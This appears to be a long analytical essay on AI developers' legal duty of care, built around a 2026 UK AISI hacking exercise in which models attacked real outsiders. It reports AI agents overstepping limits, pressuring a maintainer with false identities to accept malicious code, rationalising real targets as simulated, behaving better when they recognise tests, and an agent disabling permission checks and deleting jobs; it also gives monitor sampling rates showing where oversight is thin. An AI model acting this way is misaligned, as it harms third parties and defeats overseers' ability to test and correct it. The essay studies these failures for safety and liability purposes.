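The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated computer network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran this task 122 times across seven models. It gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking. Both choices were common practice because testers wanted to measure the most a model could do.

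Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one other run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

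Nine out of 43 is 21%, but that is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left. The runs therefore lacked the independence that the usual formulas require.

UK AISI's own mistakes contributed to the incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the instructions in some runs prohibited using the network that the intended solution required. But models also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and it admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring detected suspicious traffic on 28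 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began.

### Replaying the attack

When a long task fills the space a model has for text, the software has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used this step to rerun the incident for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue, while a second program simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

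After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its conduct did not change. With all 16 additions, it kept attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it kept attacking in three of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues find those three runs concerning, and with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 31%. But the other 22 runs would be important in a negligence claim, because an explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, takes almost no effort to write, and was missing from the original exercise.

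Other models also showed the gap between answers and conduct seen in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. For some of them, the gap nearly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. A developer who tested a model by asking it about the ethics of an attack could still have been badly misled.

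The researchers also identified 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 sometimes cited dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although it was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", but a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its actions. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) notes that the institute could not establish whether the reasoning caused the attack or merely justified it.

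In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 gave up unprompted only 2% of the time when restarted partway through the attack or later, according to Tech Times UK. The figure was 5% in another experiment, in which the researchers added evidence that the targets were real. The two organisations shared findings as they worked, so their results are not wholly independent, but both found that facts about the target made little difference once the attack was under way.

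### Eight models in 100 simulated exercises

The institute then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the incident was a one-off. The table, from Järviniemi and colleagues, shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column gives the main reason for not completing an attack, as stated in the model's written reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
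|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

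GPT-5.5 has a perfect score of 0%, but mainly because it ran into practical obstacles or expected to. A developer who saw only the score might have concluded that the model respected the limits of its task. The rate rose to 7% and then 32% for OpenAI's next two models in the table, which were more capable.

OpenAI's own test ranked those two models in the opposite order. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when facing a difficult or impossible task, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests before Astra's release in which it attacked more often than Sol. The scenarios were different, and in 89% of the institute's runs Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. Astra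 might behave differently in a scenario it took to be real. Even so, a developer could not reasonably rely on its own result of 0% and ignore an outside result of 32%.

### Better training or better recognition

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5. Training may have made them less willing to attack, or they may have become better at recognising tests and behave well when they do. If the second explanation is right, they might still attack in situations that don't look like tests.

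In the simulated exercises, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test (one that checks whether a model acts as intended) in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The newer Anthropic models scored much higher on both measures, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute these models' improvement to better alignment.

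Anthropic leans towards the first explanation and, according to XenoSpectrum, suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed. Anthropic's September assessment of its own incidents offers some experimental support. When Anthropic added more alignment exercises to a model's training, biased reasoning declined on a test kept out of training. This is better evidence about the cause than a comparison of released models, which differ in many ways, though a model might recognise that test too.

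Suppose a newer model attacks 60% of the time when it suspects nothing, as often as Mythos 5 did overall, and never attacks when it suspects a test. For its overall rate to fall to 1%, it would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs. If it suspected one in 70% of runs, it would still attack in 18%, and something else would have to explain the rest of the improvement. It is hard to measure how often a model suspects a test, because it may recognise one without writing anything down.

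A model can also notice that it is in a simulation without realising that anyone is testing its conduct. It may then be more willing to attack, because nobody would get hurt, and the test would overstate the danger. In a simulated version of one of its own incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such action about 30% of the time. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. In the institute's exercises, they had attacked in no more than 1% of runs. Neither the 30% nor the 1% figure is a reliable estimate of what they would do in a real hacking exercise.

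### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test, which may change how it behaves. The simplest measure is how often the model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test, as in the 2% figure for Mythos 5. This misses cases where the model recognises a test but does not write it down. The newsletter Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned tests much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it wrote down less of its reasoning, so its true rate may be higher still. Asking the model afterwards can catch some of what it left out, but the question may itself make the model suspect a test.

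Anthropic also looks in a model's internals for signs that it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links the model's recognition of a test to a particular choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

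An earlier, similar figure for Claude Mythos Preview uses a looser measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts the model privately considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected its behaviour.

None of these rates measures how much recognising the test improved the model's behaviour. The main complaint in cheema's post is that Anthropic's published account of Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of this effect. The rates also need to be compared with rates in ordinary use, because a model that suspected a test in 40% of both tests and ordinary conversations would not be distinguishing between them. Järviniemi and colleagues cite one such rate from OpenAI, which found statements about being in a simulation in 0.76% of traffic from internal use.

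### Suppressing recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic had tried to measure the effect directly in 2025. It reported the attempt in Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its tests. The model behaved unusually well in alignment tests, but about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit included a remark by the model that it might be in a test. The researchers wanted to know whether its good behaviour depended on recognising the tests.

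The researchers looked for patterns in the model's activations associated with tests and with fake or suspicious material. They then reran the tests with those patterns suppressed to see whether the model behaved worse. Any interference with activations can disrupt a model, so they also made random changes to the activations for comparison.

Suppressing some of the patterns increased bad behaviour, so part of the model's good record seems to have depended on recognising tests. But even with the patterns suppressed, the model's rate of bad behaviour was generally similar to or lower than that of earlier Claude models, which suggests that some of the improvement was real.

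The researchers used internal evidence to check a behavioural result in a way that more tests of the same kind could not. A behavioural tester can make the scenarios more realistic but cannot be sure that the model has stopped recognising them as tests. The researchers needed only to find and weaken some relevant patterns inside the model, without fully explaining how it made decisions. The main limitation is that the model may have recognised tests through other patterns that they missed.

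The usual defence against a duty to investigate with interpretability is that it is too new to rely on. That defence is weaker for a check the developer has already used on its own model. If a later model often recognises tests, a claimant could reasonably ask why the developer did not repeat the check.

### Comparing matched tasks

A purely behavioural comparison could also reveal some hidden conduct. For example, a developer that uses a model for safety research might suspect that it does worse work there than on other tasks without saying so. Reading the model's reasoning might not confirm or rule this out. OpenAI found that models in the GPT-6 Astra class could evade its monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, largely in tests that instructed them to try.

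The developer could instead write a set of coding tasks and present each one twice, once as safety research and once as research to make models more capable. Suppose the model completes 20% of the tasks when they are presented as safety research and 30% when they are presented as capability research. With 100 tasks, the gap could be due to chance, but with 1,000 it almost certainly would not be.

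The second version would serve the same purpose as a placebo group. A score of 20% alone might mean only that the tasks were hard, but difficulty could not easily explain a lower score on one of two matched versions.

Such a comparison would not explain the gap. A covert drop in quality would be more serious for this developer than an open refusal, because the developer might rely on the poor work. It can use matched tasks to check for such a drop without understanding the model's internals.

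### Anthropic's search for other incidents

Anthropic found four incidents of its own in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Its September assessment covers seven runs and four models. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. UK AISI, by contrast, had opened its connection on purpose. In the most serious case Anthropic found, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

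The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts from runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it disclosed three incidents on 30 July. But the AI agent it relied on for the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed these in August while gathering records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

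Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first screened them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

The second search was much wider, and it found all four known incidents again, which was a useful check. But that result is still compatible, at the upper 95% confidence limit, with a method that misses up to 53% of such incidents. Using a model as the reviewer also called for caution, because Anthropic found that some of its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. They concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

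Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

The company had three main reasons for changing its view of Mythos 5. In replays, clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's conduct until that evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw individual pieces of the same evidence, without the rest of the task, were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. Interpretability work "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. The first two checks were behavioural and gave stronger evidence than the interpretability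 work.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake in its incident. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target. The model attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A test designed around the failure of Mythos 5 might therefore have missed this mistake.

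### When a risk becomes foreseeable

Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has since added one. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable developer should have thought of such a test earlier.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gave some warning on 22 July 2026, three days before the unsanctioned actions in the institute's exercise began. It reported that UK AISI had tested whether five models would break the limits of hacking tasks, with 475 runs for each model. All five did, at rates between 7.8% and 14.1%. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, equal to about 37 runs.

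The institute nevertheless says that what happened next was more extensive and severe than it had anticipated. That is believable, because looking up an answer online is very different from deceiving a stranger into accepting malicious code. Courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the type of harm, not the exact sequence of events, so the outcome may depend on how broadly a court describes the type. By 22 July, it was foreseeable that a model would go outside the limits of a hacking exercise, but it is more debatable whether anyone should have expected it to target real people.

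That argument became much weaker once the institute and Anthropic published their reports. *Vassallo* held manufacturers to an expert's knowledge, so the reports are relevant even to a developer that has never seen such behaviour in its own models. Anthropic would have gained only limited protection by not publishing, because the January incident was already in its files. A claimant could argue that a reasonable search would have found the incident months earlier.

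The reports concern hacking exercises with safeguards switched off, and Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use. It also found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The reports would therefore do little to help someone injured by a chatbot's medical advice show that the harm was foreseeable.

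For a developer that runs similar exercises, the obvious precautions are to isolate the test network, state what is off limits and monitor the runs as they happen. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A developer can take all of these precautions without understanding how the model works. If a similar incident injured someone now, the claimant would probably have a stronger case that the developer failed to take them than that it failed to understand the model's internals.

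The published work on evaluation awareness has a wider effect because it concerns the reliability of the tests themselves. A developer can no longer claim it had no reason to suspect that its model might behave better in tests than in use. If it relies on clean results, it should be able to show how it checked for that difference, whether by suppressing the model's internal recognition of tests or by comparing the results with records from actual use.

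## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and METR's review of it

On 14 August, about two weeks after the British incident, Anthropic published its own case for the safety of Mythos 5 in its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026). Part of the report is about misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The report is a good example of a developer's investigation because Anthropic states its conclusion, its evidence and several reasons to doubt both.

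Anthropic's misalignment argument considers only cases where a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with those systems, or with people's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, such as secretly doing poor work on safety research, planting backdoors in code or copying itself to outside computers. The argument covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable unreleased model, called Model 2, as they stood on 15 July. It doesn't cover bad medical advice or harmful conversations with suicidal users, so the rating is of little use in an ordinary injury claim. Anthropic's reasoning is more relevant, because a developer could argue the same way about smaller harms.

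### The structure of the argument

Anthropic separates the misalignment it knows about from severe misalignment it may have missed. The unknown kind could be pervasive, affecting behaviour across a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only with particular inputs, like the planted flaws in *Sleeper Agents*. For each kind, the company treats the risk as the product of how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the company is to fail to prevent that harm.

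| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance of failing to prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low expected harm, combining likelihood and severity | (see left) | Low |

Most of these ratings depend on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which Anthropic defines as the ability to deliberately undermine the methods it uses to test and monitor them. If a model is bad at hiding misconduct and staff have seen little of it, there probably is little, but the same observation is much weaker evidence if the model is good at hiding it.

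Claims about what a model cannot do normally rest on behavioural tests. In the report's October 2025 pilot version, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to. But a model that was good at hiding could also hide that ability, which is the problem Mahran's proof describes. Reading a model's written reasoning offers some protection, but thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among the company's disclosures that it had exposed this reasoning to grading pressure during training. This pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that graders like without changing what it does.

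The evidence on known misalignment is Anthropic's record of tests and incidents. Anthropic thought its models misbehaved mainly because they were trying to do well at their assigned tasks, and it had seen no sign of covert misalignment. It cautioned that deliberately poor work is hard to detect and that it had not yet read the transcripts of the British incident.

### Evidence about misalignment that nobody has found

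Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to be present. It found none in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. It also deliberately trained some models to be misaligned, and their bad behaviour was easy to notice, although a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face has made it less confident in this evidence. It thinks its actual training process is somewhat unlikely to have produced misalignment that stayed hidden until deployment. Finally, its alignment assessment, which consists largely of behavioural tests, found none, and Anthropic believes that evaluation awareness did not seriously distort the result.

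Four lines of evidence can make a strong case if their errors are independent. If each would wrongly reassure Anthropic one time in five, all four would do so only once in 625 cases. But most of them rely on the assumption that Anthropic would notice severe misalignment if it occurred. If the claim about covert capabilities is wrong, they could all fail together.

Experience with earlier models is also only as reliable as the search through their records. Anthropic did not find the January hacking incident until August. Although the incident was not severe, pervasive misalignment, it shows that serious misconduct could go unnoticed in the company's files for about seven months.

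For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic makes weaker versions of the same arguments, because auditors are more likely to miss behaviour that seldom appears. Anthropic also argues that its current models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe in any of the eight ways, since that would require doing many difficult things correctly.

The case for Mythos 5 depends mainly on what Anthropic has seen its models do, what it thinks they cannot do, and whether its staff would notice a problem in time. Anthropic has used interpretability in alignment assessments, for example to suppress Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, but no claim in this argument is devoted to it, and the case doesn't depend on explaining how Mythos 5 makes decisions.

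### Whether monitoring would catch the rest

For reversible harm that arises in internal use, the argument that Anthropic would notice in time has four steps. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts. Many of these would happen where Anthropic monitors its models. The company would probably detect at least one of them, and would then probably prevent the harm. If each step has a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 66%.

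The second step depends on how much activity the monitors examine. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's commentary, gives the figures for internal traffic. A "tool call" is a model's request to run a program or take some other action.

| Type of traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning in common agent software | Model's output | All |
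| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | Model's output | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

If a model made ten attempts in traffic sampled at 25%, the monitor would have about a 94% chance of reading at least one. At 0.2%, the chance would be 2%, and it would take about 1,500 attempts to raise it to 95%. After reading an attempt, the monitor would also have to identify it as one. According to the commentary, all the hacking incidents that led to the higher risk rating occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

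In another case, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computer cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because of the deletions. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A court might be unsympathetic to Anthropic over the missing record, just as Judge Selna gave the claimant more latitude because her Camry did not record software failures.

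Anthropic has since added other controls that would probably have stopped that agent. The company also deserves credit for letting someone from METR attack its monitoring system for three weeks in February and March. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards if a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case, so the argument depends mostly on such misalignment being rare.

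### Why the rating rose to "low"

Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument:

- The models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.
- Evaluation awareness might be more common than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

These concessions are serious because hidden abilities or evaluation awareness would make the behavioural tests less reliable, and a sudden change as models get larger would make earlier models a poor guide to later ones.

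The rating had been rising for months. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". In its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would have to improve its safeguards faster to keep risks low. The August rating was "low".

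Anthropic last raised the rating mainly because of the British incident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* acknowledges that the company's formal arguments probably still supported "very low", but Anthropic raised the rating anyway, before it had seen the transcripts. That was a sensible response to a warning, and better than the implant maker's in *Vassallo*. It also suggests that Anthropic did not fully trust its own method of estimating the risk, which a claimant's lawyer would probably point out.

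### METR's October review

The August report includes a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment, but that review is hardly independent. METR's review, published on 20 October, is much better evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

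They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A reassuring result is informative only if the method would have given a different result had the risk been high. Suppose there is initially a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the method never raises a false alarm. A "low" result cuts that chance to about 1% if the method detects a high risk 90% of the time, but only to about 9% if it detects one 10% of the time.

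METR's review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find gaps in the argument but could not check whether staff had run the underlying tests properly. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it did neither. METR made minor edits after receiving the company's comments and changed none of its conclusions. A possible veto might make reviewers more cautious, though these reviewers still published severe criticism.

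### Comparison with METR's other reviews

METR had been considerably more satisfied a year earlier. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it had an unredacted report, sample data from alignment assessments, written answers and interviews with key employees. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and thought the evidence for the most important parts of the argument was rigorous enough to support that conclusion.

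Limited capability was important then too. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought the model might complete hour-long software tasks reliably with a very expensive set-up, such as running it 1,000 times and taking the most common answer. METR judged that even this would probably be far below the ability needed for dangerous sabotage.

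METR disagreed mainly with Anthropic's argument that a model with dangerous goals would reveal them in its written reasoning on complex tasks. It replied that Opus 4 might act on such goals "instinctually", without writing anything that revealed them. METR considered this unlikely, and not a significant sabotage risk, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. That assessment is less reassuring for Mythos 5, given what it did in the British incident.

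The two reviews are only partly comparable, because METR saw much more evidence in 2025. But METR also raised doubts about Anthropic's methods in the reviews it wrote between them. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly because evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different argument, made in Anthropic's February report, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since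 the model's release, including METR's own tests.

Anthropic was therefore probably right about the risk even though its inquiry was inadequate. Negligence law also treats these as separate questions. If Anthropic had used the same survey to clear a more capable model that then caused harm, being right about Opus 4.6 would have been a weak defence.

### The lack of settled methods

A court would normally compare a developer's inquiry with what competent people in the field do. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has "no settled methods" for measuring the risk of humans losing control over AI. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. No one can confidently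 put an upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly speed up its own development.

For this reason, Cotra thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying companies' safety claims, which are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. Outside investigators should instead produce more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could judge whether the investigators were any good. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers cannot tell whether the investigation was thorough or lenient.

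METR faced this problem in November. It had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it described the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers still have to trust its judgment on evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

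In negligence, the lack of settled methods partly helps a developer, because a claimant cannot easily argue that it departed from accepted practice if there isn't one. But the developer can't present its own method as accepted practice either, or treat a "low" rating as the result of an established test.

### When limited capability stops being enough

An argument from limited capability can be sound. If a model cannot cause a particular harm, its developer does not need to know whether it has dangerous aims, or how its weights produce them, to rule that harm out. Similarly, a shackle with a hidden cavity is safe if it only ever carries a light load. But AI developers keep making their models more capable, so an argument that holds for one model may not hold for the next.

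For illustration, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment, and that such a model would have a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is one in 10,000. If the next model is just as likely to be misaligned but capable enough to succeed one time in 20, the risk rises fiftyfold to one in 200, even though the company's training and safeguards are no worse. In Learned Hand's terms, a deeper investigation that was too expensive for the first model could easily be justified for the second.

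A developer relying on this argument must also know a model's limits, which are becoming harder to determine. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had become saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to distinguish between them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The same month, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

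Anthropic's pilot report specified which later models its assessment would cover, a useful safeguard against applying an old argument to models it didn't fit. METR checked whether Opus 4.1 was among those covered. This approach resembles the FDA's change plans for medical software. A developer could also decide in advance which test results would require a new investigation. If it then ignored such a result, a claimant could use the company's own document as evidence of what reasonable care required.

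Once a model is capable enough to cause serious harm, the developer needs better evidence that it won't try to, or that someone would stop it. Interpretability might supply some of that evidence, but so might matched behavioural tests, wider monitoring or tighter limits on what the model can access. METR's October review found the evidence on alignment and safeguards weak while capability was still limited. So Anthropic, and any other developer whose experts should have read the review, now has notice that the same evidence may be inadequate for a stronger model.

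## Laws that require AI evaluations, and what compliance proves

METR's reviewers had no settled method to measure Anthropic's inquiry against. Lawmakers have begun to write rules about evaluating AI models, and a developer that follows them will want a court to accept them as the missing standard. The main European and American rules require either behavioural testing or public disclosure, but none requires a developer to explain how its model works.

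### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. *Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires these companies to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to find and reduce systemic risks.

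Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing, or red-teaming, so behavioural evidence is compulsory. The article also requires "model evaluation", a term broad enough to include a study of the model's internals, but it does not mention one. Because evaluations must reflect the "state of the art", what the article requires could change without an amendment. If interpretability became a reliable and standard way to detect sabotage, for example, a company that ignored it might no longer comply.

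Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, after nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Under the second paragraph of *Article 55*, a company that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

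The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is the part of the Code that covers testing. Signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The chapter's examples of model evaluations include benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations, and model organisms like those in the auditing games. Nearly all the examples are behavioural.

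The chapter also requires signatories to give evaluators adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes activations, gradients (numbers that show how small changes inside the network would alter its output) and relevant training data. Evaluators must try to reduce the risk that a model deceives them by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). A signatory may therefore have to provide access to its model's internals, but it can comply without understanding how they work.

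These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself and request access to the source code to do so.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Its fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it handles catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists the framework's topics, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities and "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks".

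The law does not specify an evaluation method, and developers choose their own thresholds. They must describe their approach to outside assessment but need not hire an assessor. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), earlier drafts would have made developers describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and pay for an independent audit every year from 2030. Legislators dropped both requirements, and an analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

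SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Harmful advice to one user falls well outside that definition. The law also did not cover the summer's best-known AI hack, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury.

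New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, and the Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it into line with California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk says the largest developers' main duty is to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

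| Rule | Evidence it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Behavioural; study of internals optional | In force and enforceable |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Mostly behavioural; access to internals where appropriate | In use, but voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Either kind; the developer chooses | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Either kind; the developer chooses | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

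A developer that complies with Article 55 of the EU AI Act can prove that it ran adversarial tests on its model and documented them. Compliance with California's SB 53 is much weaker evidence of a careful investigation, because it shows only that the developer published a plan and followed it, and the plan may have been poor.

### Obeying a statute and breaking one

American negligence law treats breaking a statute and obeying one differently. Under section 14 of the American Law Institute's Third Restatement, a person who breaks a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was designed to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the victim. A driver who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian is an example. Under section 16, obeying a statute is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still find that a careful person would have done more, such as driving below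 the speed limit in thick fog.

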